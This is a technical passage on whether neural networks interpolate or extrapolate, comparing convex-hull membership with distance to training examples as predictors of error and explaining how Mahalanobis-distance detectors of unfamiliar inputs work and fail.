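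Whether a new point falls inside the hull depends on the exact shape of the data as well as the number of dimensions it spans. Suppose a path has 20 straight segments of equal length, each at right angles to all the others. The path spans 20 dimensions, but with 200 random training points on it, a new random point has about an 80% chance of being inside the hull, because it only needs a training point on each side of it on the same segment. A circle spans just two dimensions, but a new point on it is outside the hull however many training points there are, because the hull is a polygon that touches the circle only at the training points.

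Two-dimensional plots can make points outside a convex hull look as if they are inside it. Balestriero and colleagues plotted the corners of high-dimensional cubes using eight common methods for reducing data to two dimensions. Each corner is outside the hull of the others, but in the plots many appeared to be surrounded by other corners.

### The theorem about random points

Balestriero and colleagues also support their claim with a theorem they credit to a 1988 paper by Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi. The theorem concerns N training points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. As they state it, when d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the convex hull of the training points tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is below it.

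Bárány and Füredi proved something different, about the chance that N random points in d dimensions are all in convex position, meaning that none of them is inside the hull of the others. *A Note on Sylvester's Four-Point Problem* (Bárány, 2001) restates their result that, as d grows, this chance tends to 1 when N is below 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 when N is above d × 2^(d/2).

The two events can have very different probabilities when N is large. Suppose each of 50,000 points has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being inside the hull of the others. We would expect about 50 of them to be inside, so the set is very unlikely to be in convex position. But a new point from the same source would still be outside the hull about 99.9% of the time.

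The half of the theorem about small datasets still holds after the correction. If every point is almost certain to lie outside the hull of the others, a new point is almost certain to lie outside the hull too. The other half fails, because a new point is likely to fall inside only with far more data than the theorem requires. For a ball, *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (2020) credits Pivovarov with showing that this takes roughly d^(d/2) points. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (2020) also describes the threshold for a ball as superexponential, meaning it grows faster than any fixed number raised to the power d. For Gaussian points, *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (2018) puts the switch from almost always outside to almost always inside at around e^(d/2) points.

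| What becomes likely | Rough number of points | With d = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| In a ball, at least one of the points is inside the hull of the others | between 2^(d/2)/d and d × 2^(d/2) | 1,100 to 980,000 |
| In a Gaussian, a new point is inside | e^(d/2) | 3.3 million |
| In a ball, a new point is inside | d^(d/2) | 1.4 × 10²² |

These formulas apply as d becomes very large, so the last column is only a guide to scale. The Gaussian threshold agrees with the calculation above, since the normal tail at √d shrinks at roughly the rate e^(−d/2). For other distributions, that tail generalizes to half-space depth, which is the smallest share of the distribution that a plane through a point can cut off on one side. *Threshold for the expected measure of random polytopes* (2022) uses half-space depth to look for similar thresholds in a broad family of distributions.

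The measurements by Balestriero and colleagues also fit poorly with the theorem as they state it. For 30 features, it puts the threshold at 1,100 training images, yet none of CIFAR's test images fell inside the hull of its 50,000 training images. Their broader conclusion still holds, and the correction strengthens it, because it takes more data than they claimed for new inputs to fall inside the hull.

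### What follows for errors

If every test image is outside the hull, hull membership gives them all the same score and cannot separate correct predictions from wrong ones. As an error detector, it has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing. Rejecting every input outside the hull would reject the whole CIFAR-10 test set, including the 90% or more that a good classifier gets right.

The same problem appears in a small early experiment, in which Marcus trained a network to copy even numbers written in binary. The network copied some new even numbers correctly but systematically failed on odd ones, and Marcus used this difference to distinguish interpolation from extrapolation. But binary numbers of a given length are corners of a cube, and every corner is outside the convex hull of the others. By the hull definition, the network was extrapolating both when it succeeded and when it failed.

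Distance to the hull does separate the two cases. Suppose the inputs are five-digit binary numbers and the training set contains every even number except the one being tested. The held-out number is 0.5 from the hull. Every odd number is at least 1 away, because its last digit is 1 and the last digit of every training example is 0.

A point can be outside the hull by very little. With 1,000 training points evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, all the other points on the circle are outside the hull, but by no more than 0.000005. So the finding that test images are outside the hull does not show that networks can handle inputs far from their training data.

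CIFAR-10 test images are further out than that, though still fairly close to the hull. Yousefzadeh found that their distances from it in pixel space ranged from 1% to 27% of its diameter and averaged 10%. When Yousefzadeh shuffled the pixel values within the dataset, destroying the pictures, the shuffled test images were also outside the hull of the shuffled training images, but much further away. High accuracy on the ordinary test set is therefore evidence about performance on new photographs of familiar kinds of object, but little evidence about performance on other kinds of input. Yousefzadeh and Mollick give the example of an object classifier that labels a liver scan as a truck with 100% confidence.

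Balestriero and colleagues go further and argue that a model's behaviour inside the hull barely affects its performance on new inputs, since almost none of those inputs are there. Yousefzadeh thinks the inside matters more, because a decision boundary that training creates between two groups of examples can continue through the surface of the hull, and where it comes out affects how the model labels images just outside. The training examples don't fully determine the boundary's path beyond the hull. In a two-dimensional experiment, Yousefzadeh trained a network with 30 neurons in three ways. All three versions separated the training examples perfectly, but their boundaries could take different shapes outside the hull. Yousefzadeh concludes that success on new images depends on having enough parameters to shape these extensions and on a training method that shapes them well.

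### Objections to the definition

The convex hull gives negligible directions as much weight as important ones. For example, Gaussian data might have a standard deviation of 1 in ten directions and 0.001 in another twenty. Stretching the twenty small directions by a factor of 1,000 turns the data into a round 30-dimensional cloud without changing which points are inside the hull, so with 50,000 training points, at least 94% of new points are outside. Many of these points would be inside if the twenty small directions were ignored, and they miss the hull by less than about 0.01.

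Yousefzadeh and Mollick reply that the distances to the hull in real image data are too large to dismiss as a side effect of high dimension. They moved each CIFAR-10 test image to the nearest point on the hull, and the resulting images were usually vague and hard to recognise. A trained network's accuracy fell from above 90% on the original images to 33% on the moved ones.

This experiment answers the objection about tiny distances, at least in pixel space, but it exposes another weakness in the definition. A point on the surface of the hull counts as interpolation, so by this definition the network did far better when extrapolating to real photographs than when interpolating on blends of training images. The hull contains many such blends, along with empty regions between groups of examples. Yousefzadeh and Mollick therefore propose judging a model by whether an input is within the scope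 of its task, such as recognising everyday objects. That scope can include points outside the hull and exclude points inside it. However, a computer can find the surface of the hull exactly, and nobody has a comparable method for finding the limits of a task.

The AI researcher François Chollet defends the older view that networks interpolate, but he uses the word to mean moving between known examples along a manifold. The "Fundamentals of ML" chapter of *Deep Learning with Python* describes natural data as lying on such a manifold, a smooth and possibly curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. For example, a series of small changes can turn one handwritten digit into another, with every image along the way still looking like a digit. Averaging the pixels of two digits, which is the kind of operation used to build the convex hull, usually produces an image that is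 not a digit.

Under this definition, a test image outside the hull can still be an interpolation, just as a new point on a circle can lie between two training points along the curve. Yousefzadeh considered a version of this idea, in which a network learns a low-dimensional space where test images do fall inside the hull, and found no sign of such a space in the 64 features of the trained ResNet. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replies in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* that most test points are inside the hull once one recovers a suitable low-dimensional space. Either way, Yousefzadeh's result does not refute Chollet, because test images on a surface that is still curved in feature space would fall outside the hull, as new points on a circle do.

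Balestriero and colleagues call for geometric definitions of interpolation and extrapolation that better match how well models perform. Chollet's definition is harder to apply than hull membership, since nobody has an exact description of the surface on which photographs lie. But it leads to a prediction about errors, which hull membership cannot do when every input is outside the hull. Chollet argues that interpolation only works for inputs very close to the training examples, and that those examples must cover the surface densely, especially near decision boundaries. If he is right, errors should be more common where training examples are sparse.

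## Are errors more common outside the hull or far from training examples?

Errors are more common far from the training examples, as Chollet's account predicts. Being outside the convex hull is a much less reliable sign of error. Bonnasse-Gahot made the most direct comparison of the two in 2022, using small image classifiers.

The comparison needs a space where some test images are inside the hull and others are outside. Practically every test image is outside the hull in both pixel space and the last hidden layer, so Bonnasse-Gahot looked for a smaller set of coordinates that could describe the layer's activations.

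### Compressing the last hidden layer

A toy example in the same paper shows that whether a stimulus is inside the hull can depend on the choice of coordinates. Two artificial neurons respond to a stimulus on a line, each most strongly at its own preferred position. Every stimulus between two training stimuli on the line is inside their hull. But plotting one neuron's response against the other's bends the line into a curve, and the same stimuli are then outside the hull, just as a new point on a circle is outside the hull of the other points on it.

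Bonnasse-Gahot trained networks on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Some were multilayer perceptrons, in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, and others were convolutional networks, which are better suited to images. The networks varied in size and therefore in accuracy, but the last hidden layer always had 128 neurons.

After training each network, Bonnasse-Gahot fitted an autoencoder to its activations. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds the input from that layer. If a middle layer of four numbers is enough to rebuild the activations well, four coordinates are enough to describe them. Bonnasse-Gahot tested the rebuilt activations by feeding them to the original output layer and measuring its accuracy. On artificial data with a known number of dimensions, accuracy stopped improving once the middle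 layer had that many numbers.

For the real images, eight coordinates were enough to match the original network's accuracy, and sometimes four were. More accurate networks needed fewer coordinates. Almost all test images were inside the hull of the training images with two, four or eight coordinates, and about half were with 16. This roughly agrees with the Gaussian calculation in the previous section, which, for a typical new point and 50,000 training points, gives about 117 training points beyond the plane in eight dimensions and 1.6 in 16.

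So the same test images can be inside the hull in one description of a layer and outside it in another. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, a 2026 paper, concludes that both sides of the interpolation dispute are probably right, because most predictions are close to interpolation along the manifold but count as extrapolation under the hull definition.

### Distance against hull membership

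In the 16-coordinate space, about half the test images were inside the hull and half outside, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare the effect of hull membership with that of distance to the nearest training image. Bonnasse-Gahot used a logistic regression to estimate how much each one changed the odds of a correct answer when the other stayed the same. Distance mattered more, and the networks were more likely to classify an image correctly if it was closer to a training image. Being inside the hull also helped for the perceptrons on MNIST, but this effect was not reliable across the other networks, datasets and distance measures.

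Comparing error rates only by hull membership would be misleading, because images inside the hull also tend to be closer to training images. Suppose a network misclassifies 2% of near images and 10% of far ones, whether they are inside the hull or outside it. If 80% of the images inside are near, compared with 30% of those outside, the error rates are 3.6% inside and 7.6% outside, even though hull membership has no effect at any given distance. In Bonnasse-Gahot's data, misclassified images were further from the training set than correctly classified ones, both inside the hull and outside it.

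A network does well on inputs similar to its training examples and gets worse as they become less similar, with no sudden change at the surface of the hull. Chollet calls this pattern local generalisation. Errors can be more likely on an input in an empty region inside the hull than on one just outside it with many training examples nearby.

The pattern was stronger in more accurate networks, where the distances of right and wrong answers overlapped less. This suggests that these networks had not become better at handling distant inputs. Bonnasse-Gahot concludes that they succeed by placing new images close to training images.

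The one exception was the perceptrons trained on CIFAR-10, which were poor classifiers. Some of the distance measures did not follow the pattern for them. Bonnasse-Gahot argues that this fits the main claim, because a poor network has not learned a space where closeness means much. That is plausible, but it also means that distance can't be trusted as a warning of error until someone has checked the feature space. One of the measures, distance to the nearest training image of the correct class, couldn't serve as a warning anyway, because computing it requires knowing the correct class.

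The experiments were also limited to small networks with ten classes each and to test images from the same distribution as the training images. In addition, whether an image is outside the hull depends on the autoencoder. Suppose an autoencoder maps two training images to (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and a test image to (0, 0), halfway between them. Another autoencoder could add the square of the first coordinate to the second, then subtract it before rebuilding the activations. It would rebuild the activations just as well, but the training images would be at (−1, 1) and (1, 1), and the test image, still at (0, 0), would be outside their hull.

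The networks also kept their accuracy with fewer than sixteen coordinates, so hull membership in sixteen depends partly on details that the classifier can do without. Using fewer coordinates would not have made the hull a useful warning signal, because with eight or fewer, nearly every image is inside, and hull membership again gives almost all of them the same score.

### Combining hull distance with the margin

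Yousefzadeh kept the original 64-dimensional feature space, where every CIFAR-10 test image is outside the hull. But 78.3% of them were closer to the hull than to the nearest decision boundary, where their predicted label would change.

Moving test images onto the hull in feature space did not change accuracy, although doing the same in pixel space cut it to 33%. Yousefzadeh takes this to mean that no decision boundary separates the test images from their nearest points on the hull. If so, the network still misclassifies the same images after they are moved onto the hull, so their small distance outside it did not cause the errors.

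The two spaces behave differently because the nearest point on the hull is a weighted average of different training images in each space. In feature space, 78% of the training images in the average had the same label as the test image, compared with 27% in pixel space. For one test image of a cat, the four largest contributors in pixel space were a cat, a car, a deer and a dog, while the largest contributors in feature space were all cats.

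Yousefzadeh also proposed an ambiguity score, which is the margin minus the distance to the hull. It is high when an image is far from any boundary and close to the hull, and negative when the nearest boundary is closer than the hull.

| Image | Margin | Distance to hull | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test image, a cat | 2.546 | 0.508 | 2.04 |
| Test image 732, a bird between wires | 0.3745 | 2.143 | −1.77 |
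| Image 732 with the wires removed | 1.225 | 0.605 | 0.62 |
| Another test image | 2.494 | 0.845 | 1.65 |
| The same image, altered to fool the network | 0.0001 | 0.640 | −0.64 |

The last row is an adversarial example, an image with small changes chosen to make the network give a wrong answer. The changes moved this image closer to the hull, so distance to the hull alone would make it look safer than the original. Its score is negative only because its margin shrank to almost zero. Yousefzadeh found that the adversarial version of every test image was closer to a boundary than to the hull, and suggests treating a very small margin as a sign of tampering.

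That rule works only against attacks that stop just past the boundary. Hein and colleagues used a different attack to alter CIFAR-10 test images, and their network's average confidence on the altered images rounded to 100%. Such high confidence implies large logit gaps, so these images were probably far from any boundary.

Yousefzadeh's study is about ambiguity and gives no error rates for different scores. Many of the images it ranks as most ambiguous had been hard for people to classify in earlier experiments, which is encouraging but indirect evidence that the score tracks errors. About 21.7% of test images score below zero, but fewer than 10% are misclassified. Even if a cutoff of zero caught every error, more than half of the images it flagged would be correctly classified.

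### Larger models and new kinds of data

Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) tested the link between distance and errors on data from a new source in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise breast cancer metastases in small patches of lymph node tissue from one Dutch hospital, then gave it 34,904 patches from another hospital that prepares and stains its slides differently. The AUROC for telling cancerous patches from healthy ones was 0.98 on new slides from the first hospital and 0.94 on those from the second.

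Their distance score is a variant of k-NN distance. It scales every activation to length 1, averages the distances to the k nearest training patches and divides by √2, so 0 means identical and 1 is the largest possible value. With k = 10, the median score at the second hospital was 0.11 for correct answers and 0.19 for wrong ones.

Correct answers and errors still overlap a lot. Rejecting every answer that scored above 0.21 would catch fewer than half of the errors and lose a tenth of the correct answers. Confidence also tended to fall as distance rose, with a rank correlation of −0.85 among correct answers. Low confidence may therefore flag many of the same patches that distance does, and Pizzochero and Ratti did not test whether using both helps.

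They also measured distances for ESM-2, a model with 650 million parameters that fills in missing parts of protein sequences. For proteins added to a database in 2026, years after the model was trained, correct answers had a median score of 0.17, which shows that new proteins are often close to old ones. They give no figures for wrong answers, so it is unclear whether errors are further away.

Evidence on a much larger scale comes from CLIP, the image model that uses written descriptions. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched a training set of about 400 million captioned web images for the closest match to each test sketch. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two activations point in the same direction. CLIP classified 35% of sketches correctly when the closest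 match had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% when the training set contained a near-duplicate.

About three in ten answers were wrong even with a near-duplicate in the training set, possibly because CLIP learns from captions, and a web caption may not mention the object CLIP is tested on.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then retrained CLIP to test whether nearby training images were responsible for its success. They started with a reduced training set of 200 million images. Removing the 50 to 150 million most similar to the test set hurt accuracy far more than removing the same number at random. But accuracy fell only slightly when they removed only the images that were closer to a test image than anything in the much smaller ImageNet training set. Very close matches therefore explain little of CLIP's overall performance, even though accuracy is higher on test images that have them. A sketch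 with no close match among 400 million images may also be hard to classify simply because it is unusual.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment on what kind of closeness matters for language models. They trained Olmo 3, a model with public training data, on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both those questions and the other half. Accuracy barely changed when they instead trained the model on the existing documents closest to the MuSR questions in an embedding space (activations from a separate model built for comparing texts).

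This suggests that sharing a topic with the training data is less useful than sharing a problem's structure. However, the highest cosine similarity to any existing document was only around 0.4. The same embedding was more informative on programming problems, where 60% to 85% of pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were versions of the same problem.

Closeness also depends on how distance is defined. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, another 2026 paper, describes each input by how small changes to the network's weights would affect the output for that input. A network trained on handwritten digits was more accurate on printed digits when the printed and handwritten digits were more similar by this measure.

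Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, measured a different distance, between the classes of two objects. They replaced objects in scenes with objects from other photographs and compared the new object's class with the original's. All 35 models they tested became less accurate as the two classes grew further apart, losing between 9 and 19 percentage points from the closest pairs to the furthest. The object and the scene could each be familiar even when the combination was not. Accuracy declined steadily when they took the distances from the weights of image classifiers, but distances based on the meanings of the class names produced differently shaped curves.

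### What happens to confidence far from the data

The theorem of Hein and colleagues shows that a network can become more confident as an input moves away from its training data, if the input grows large enough. Low confidence therefore won't always flag distant errors. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions on unfamiliar inputs usually drift towards a constant that keeps expected loss low. Both results are right, but they concern different ways of being far from the training data.

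Hein and colleagues checked their theorem by multiplying images of random noise by larger and larger numbers until the network was 99.9% confident. The median multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for photographs of house numbers. Most of the resulting inputs were not valid images because their pixel values were outside the allowed range. Training the CIFAR-10 network to have low confidence on noise raised the median multiplier to 45.3, but multiplied noise could still make the network 99.9% confident.

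The effect comes from the network's design. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of terms that fade with distance from each training example. Far from all the examples, every logit approaches zero, so every class gets about the same probability. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, a 2023 follow-up, keeps the ReLU layers but adds an extra class to the output. It proves that this class dominates the original ones far from the data, so the confidence of predictions for the original classes can't become arbitrarily high there.

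The constant in Kang and colleagues' result is the best single prediction a network could make for all inputs. For an ordinary classifier, it is each class's share of the training data, such as 10% each for ten equally common classes. Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on altered or unusual versions of the same kinds of data, including noisy photographs, sketches and product reviews by new users. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The networks' predictions were closer to the constant on test sets that were easier to distinguish.

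The evidence from reviews is weaker than the rest because Kang and colleagues kept only misclassified new reviews. Wrong answers tend to have lower confidence anyway, so this selection may cause some of the drift seen in the reviews.

Their explanation is close to the one Pearce and colleagues gave for low softmax confidence. An unfamiliar input's activation lies mostly outside the few directions that the later layers respond to, so it shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. In the networks they examined, the biases alone produced an output close to the best constant prediction.

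The formula for a logit, w·z + b, explains both results. Suppose a network with two classes and no bias gives a typical cat a logit gap of 4, or 98.2% confidence. Tripling the activation z raises the gap to 12 and the confidence to 99.9994%. Shrinking z to a quarter of its length lowers the gap to 1 and the confidence to 73%. When z is zero, only the bias remains, and since this network has none, the confidence is 50%.

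The theorem of Hein and colleagues is therefore the better guide when inputs can become very large, as with a measurement that has no upper limit. The drift towards a constant is more likely when inputs stay within their usual range but lack the features that the network learned to use. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes the general case, in which a network extends its outermost piece beyond the training data, whether that piece is sloped or flat.

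Ordinary unfamiliar images are somewhere in between. The CIFAR-10 network that Hein and colleagues trained had an average confidence of 94.9% on its own test set and between 73.8% and 80.0% on four other collections of photographs. Even the lower figures are far above the 10% it would have if it assigned equal probability to all ten classes.

Kang and colleagues found exceptions even among inputs of ordinary size. Adversarial digits produced larger activations than normal digits did, and predictions moved away from the constant. The same happened when they added speckled noise to photographs of faces and had a network estimate each person's age. The network gave older estimates for noisier photographs, possibly because it had learned to treat rough texture as wrinkles. In both cases, the unfamiliar input strongly triggered features the network already used. Kang and colleagues say they cannot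 yet predict in general when the drift will occur.

A classifier can still answer when its confidence is low. Kang and colleagues compared two networks on a task that gave 1 point for a correct label, deducted 4 for a wrong one and gave 0 for declining to answer. The first network, an ordinary classifier, never declined. The second learned to predict the points for each option. With ten equally common classes, a label chosen without looking at the image earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average. As the second network's predictions for the labels drifted towards this constant, declining became its best option because it scores 0. The two networks scored about the same on familiar images, but the second network's lead grew as the images became less familiar.

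## How does Mahalanobis distance detect unfamiliar inputs, and when does it fail?

A Mahalanobis detector flags an input when its activation is unusually far from every class's average activation, with distance in each direction scaled by how much the training data vary in that direction. It can be applied to a trained network without retraining, and it can catch unfamiliar inputs that the network classifies with high confidence. It works poorly when some classes vary much more than others, or when training has removed the features that would distinguish unfamiliar inputs.

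### Computing the score

An engineer first runs the training set through the network and saves each last-layer activation with its class label. The engineer then averages the activations in each class k to get the class mean, μ_k, and subtracts that mean from each activation in the class. The next step is to compute a single covariance matrix, Σ, from the resulting deviations across all classes. Σ has one row and one column per feature. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the features, and its other entries measure how much each pair of features varies together.

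The squared distance from a new activation z to class k is

MD_k(z) = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

If the features vary independently, this formula squares each deviation, divides it by that feature's variance and adds up the results. If they vary together, rotating the axes to directions along which the variation is uncorrelated gives the same kind of sum. The score is the smallest squared distance to any class mean. The engineer scores familiar images not used in training and sets the threshold at the value that 95% of them fall below. An input that scores above the threshold is rejected because its activation is unusual, but as Li and colleagues point out, it may still be a familiar kind of input.

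Suppose a class has its mean at (0, 0), with a variance of 9 in the first feature and 0.25 in the second. The point (6, 0) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 36/9 = 4, so its distance is 2. The point (0, 2) has a squared distance of 4/0.25 = 16 and a distance of 4, although its ordinary distance from the mean is only a third as large. If both features follow bell curves, 95% of the class has a squared distance below 5.99. A detector with that cutoff would accept (6, 0) and reject (0, 2).

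In the earlier example of cats and dogs plotted on a plane, the detector would reject Q and R, which the network classified with high confidence, but accept S, the fox.

### The Gaussian model behind the score

The score is closely related to a probability density. If the activations of class k follow a Gaussian with mean μ_k and covariance Σ in d dimensions, the logarithm of the density at z is

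log p_k(z) = −½ MD_k(z) − ½ log det Σ − (d/2) log 2π

The last two terms are the same for every class and every input, so the class with the smallest distance also has the highest density. In the example above, the squared distances differ by 12, so the density at (0, 2) is about 1/400 of the density at (6, 0).

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) proposed this detector in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* and justified the Gaussian model by its link to softmax. Expanding MD_k(z) gives a term, zᵀΣ⁻¹z, that is the same for every class. This term cancels when two classes are compared, leaving a difference that is linear in z, like the difference between two logits. A Gaussian model with one shared covariance therefore gives class probabilities of the same form as a softmax layer. Mahalanobis distance keeps the term that softmax loses,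 which grows as z moves away from all the classes.

This argument doesn't work in reverse, because a softmax layer can classify activations well even if they are not Gaussian. As a check, Lee and colleagues assigned each test image to the class whose mean was closest in Mahalanobis distance and found about the same accuracy as with softmax. This result supports the estimated means and covariance, but it is weak evidence about how density falls off at the edge of a class, where the detector has to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

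Their best-known result came from a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with scene photographs from the LSUN collection as the unfamiliar images. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, their method caught 90.9% of the unfamiliar ones. ODIN, the best earlier method, uses an adjusted form of softmax confidence and caught 45.6%.

Much of that success came from two additions to the basic score. One slightly altered each image to improve its score before measuring the distance, and the other combined distances from several layers. On a CIFAR-10 network, the plain last-layer distance detected 54.5% of house-number photographs, compared with 32.5% for softmax confidence and 86.6% for ODIN. The two additions raised the distance method's rate to 96.4%. Lee and colleagues also tuned the additions using examples of the unfamiliar images they wanted to detect. When they used adversarial examples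 for tuning instead, the share of LSUN images detected fell from 90.9% to 56.6%.

### Subtracting what the classes have in common

The plain Mahalanobis distance adds up squared deviations in every direction, including those unrelated to the classes. For a familiar image, each direction contributes about 1 on average, so 500 uninformative directions contribute about 500, with a standard deviation of 32 across images. If an unfamiliar image is five standard deviations out in one informative direction, that adds 25 to its score, which is less than the random variation from the uninformative directions, and the AUROC is only about 0.7.

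Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed subtracting a second distance:

RMD_k(z) = MD_k(z) − MD_0(z)

MD_0 is the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training activations, ignoring their labels. In an uninformative direction, this Gaussian is almost the same as the one for each class, so the contributions to MD_k and MD_0 nearly cancel in the difference MD_k − MD_0. In an informative direction, the class means are spread out, so the overall Gaussian is much wider, and a deviation that adds 25 to MD_k may add only about 1 to MD_0. The difference, called Relative Mahalanobis distance, measures how much better an activation fits its nearest class than it fits the training data as a whole.

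When Ren and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 images to a CIFAR-100 network, the unfamiliar images were noticeably further out only in the 120 directions with the largest variance. Relative distance raised the AUROC from 0.749 to 0.810. On a benchmark of DNA sequences, it raised the AUROC from 0.531, barely better than guessing, to 0.690. Softmax confidence, the simplest alternative, scored 0.801 and 0.665 on the same tasks, so most of the improvement only brought Mahalanobis distance level with it.

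The plain distance also became worse at detecting unfamiliar sequences as the DNA network became better at its main task. Between 50,000 and 500,000 training steps, the network's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, while the AUROC of the plain distance fell from 0.662 to 0.531. The AUROC of the relative distance rose along with accuracy. But on some networks pretrained on large general datasets and then fine-tuned, using the relative distance instead of the plain one made little difference or slightly worsened detection. On one of them, it lowered the AUROC from 0.944 to 0.931. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already removed most of the uninformative features.

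### Activations of uneven length

Mahalanobis distance can perform very differently on classifiers of similar accuracy. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested it on two ImageNet classifiers, SwinV2 and a vision transformer (ViT), which label 87.1% and 84.5% of ImageNet's test images correctly. The unfamiliar inputs came from NINCO, a set of photographs screened to exclude ImageNet's classes. The FPR95 was 31.3% for the ViT and 58.2% for SwinV2. Softmax confidence did better on SwinV2, at 48.2%.

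Müller and Hein trace the difference to the lengths of the activations. In a Gaussian with many dimensions, nearly all points have about the same length. SwinV2 has 1,024 features. If they were independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the typical length would be 32, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. The ViT's activation lengths were almost as uniform as its Gaussian model predicted, while SwinV2's varied far more than its model predicted, both between classes and within them.

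Uneven lengths matter because the shared covariance is an average over all the classes. Suppose that along some direction class A has a variance of 1 and class B, whose activations are longer, has a variance of 9. If both classes are equally common, the shared variance is 5. An unfamiliar input 4 units from A's mean is four standard deviations away by A's own spread, but only 1.8 by the shared spread, which the detector uses. A genuine member of B that is 6 units from B's mean is two standard deviations away by B's own spread, but 2.7 by the shared spread. The detector would therefore reject the member of B before the unfamiliar input.

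The proposed fix is to divide each activation by its length before computing the means, covariance and score, so that only its direction matters. The table shows the resulting FPR95 on NINCO.

| Score | SwinV2 | ViT | Average of 44 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 48.2% | 56.8% | 58.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 58.2% | 31.3% | 53.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 48.2% | 35.2% | 49.2% |
| Mahalanobis, unit length | 31.3% | 35.7% | 42.9% |
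| Relative Mahalanobis, unit length | 34.4% | 37.1% | 43.2% |

Scaling activations to unit length lowered the average FPR95 across NINCO and four other collections of unfamiliar images in 41 of the 44 models, and the overall average fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Two of the three exceptions were ViTs trained with the same recipe as the one in the table. Their activation lengths were already even, so scaling had little to correct and may have discarded some useful information.

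To check that scaling worked as intended, Müller and Hein measured how far the variance of each class differed from the shared variance. Scaling reduced this difference from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2 but left it at 0.05 for the ViT. Once the activations have unit length, Relative Mahalanobis distance no longer helps on average, which suggests that the two corrections partly address the same problem. Even the method with the best average in the table misses more than two in five unfamiliar images.

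### Why a blank image can look familiar

The plain distance also misses some images that look nothing like photographs. NINCO includes 17 sets of simple synthetic images, such as all-black images, single colours and noise. Müller and Hein count a detector as failing a set if it misses at least 10% of the images in that set. The plain distance failed 5 of the 17 sets on the model ConvNeXtV2, 10 on SwinV2 and 14 on a version of CLIP. When the activations were scaled to unit length, it failed none of the sets on any of the three models.

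Mahalanobis distance can fail to flag a blank image as unfamiliar. The image gives the network little to respond to, so its activation is often short and lies near the origin, where no ordinary photograph produces an activation. But in a Gaussian with many dimensions, a point can be nearer to the class mean than any real example is.

Suppose a class has 1,000 independent features, each with a variance of 1, and its mean is 20 units from the origin. Each feature adds about 1 to the squared distance, so a typical member of the class scores about 1,000, and a threshold that accepts 95% of the class is about 1,075. An all-zero activation is 20 units from the mean, so it scores 400. The detector rates it as more typical than the class's own members, even though their activations are about 37 units long and none is near the origin. The density is highest at the mean, but the region around the mean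 is so small compared with the space further out that almost no examples fall in it.

To test this explanation, Müller and Hein multiplied SwinV2's activations for the unfamiliar NINCO images by various constants and left those for familiar images unchanged. The detector detected every NINCO image when they doubled the activations, but none when they halved them or even set them to zero.

Short activations don't reliably indicate that an image is unfamiliar. In the models examined, noise tended to produce shorter activations than ImageNet photographs did, but NINCO's photographs tended to produce longer ones. These results qualify Pearce and colleagues' account that unfamiliar images often have short activations.

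### Choosing how much length to keep

Scaling to unit length removes all differences in length, which helped SwinV2 but slightly hurt the ViT. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, a paper first released in October 2025, make the amount adjustable by replacing each activation z with

z / ‖z‖^β

Setting β to 0 changes nothing, and setting it to 1 gives every activation unit length. With β = 0.5, lengths of 16 and 64 become 4 and 8, so a fourfold difference shrinks to a twofold one. A negative β exaggerates differences in length, and a β above 1 makes the longest activations the shortest. The best value varied widely between models and between collections of unfamiliar images.

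An engineer usually has no unfamiliar images to test the settings on, so Janiak and colleagues looked for a way to choose them using the training data. They combine two measurements. The first is the within-class spectrum, which lists the variance around the class means along each of a set of perpendicular directions, from largest to smallest. They plot the logarithms of these variances in order and fit a straight line. The steepness of the line, |s|, measures how quickly the variance drops off.

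The other is local intrinsic dimension, m, estimated from the distances between each activation and its 50 nearest neighbours. On a flat surface with m dimensions, doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of neighbours by 2^m. If 10 neighbours become 80, the local dimension is 3.

Across models, Mahalanobis distance worked better where the product m|s| was lower. Part of the reason may be that a steep spectrum makes the scores of familiar images vary widely. If the variance is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, a deviation of 0.2 adds 0.04 to the squared Mahalanobis distance in the first direction and 4 in the second. Two familiar images at the same Euclidean distance from their class mean can then have very different scores, which makes overlap with the scores of unfamiliar images more likely.

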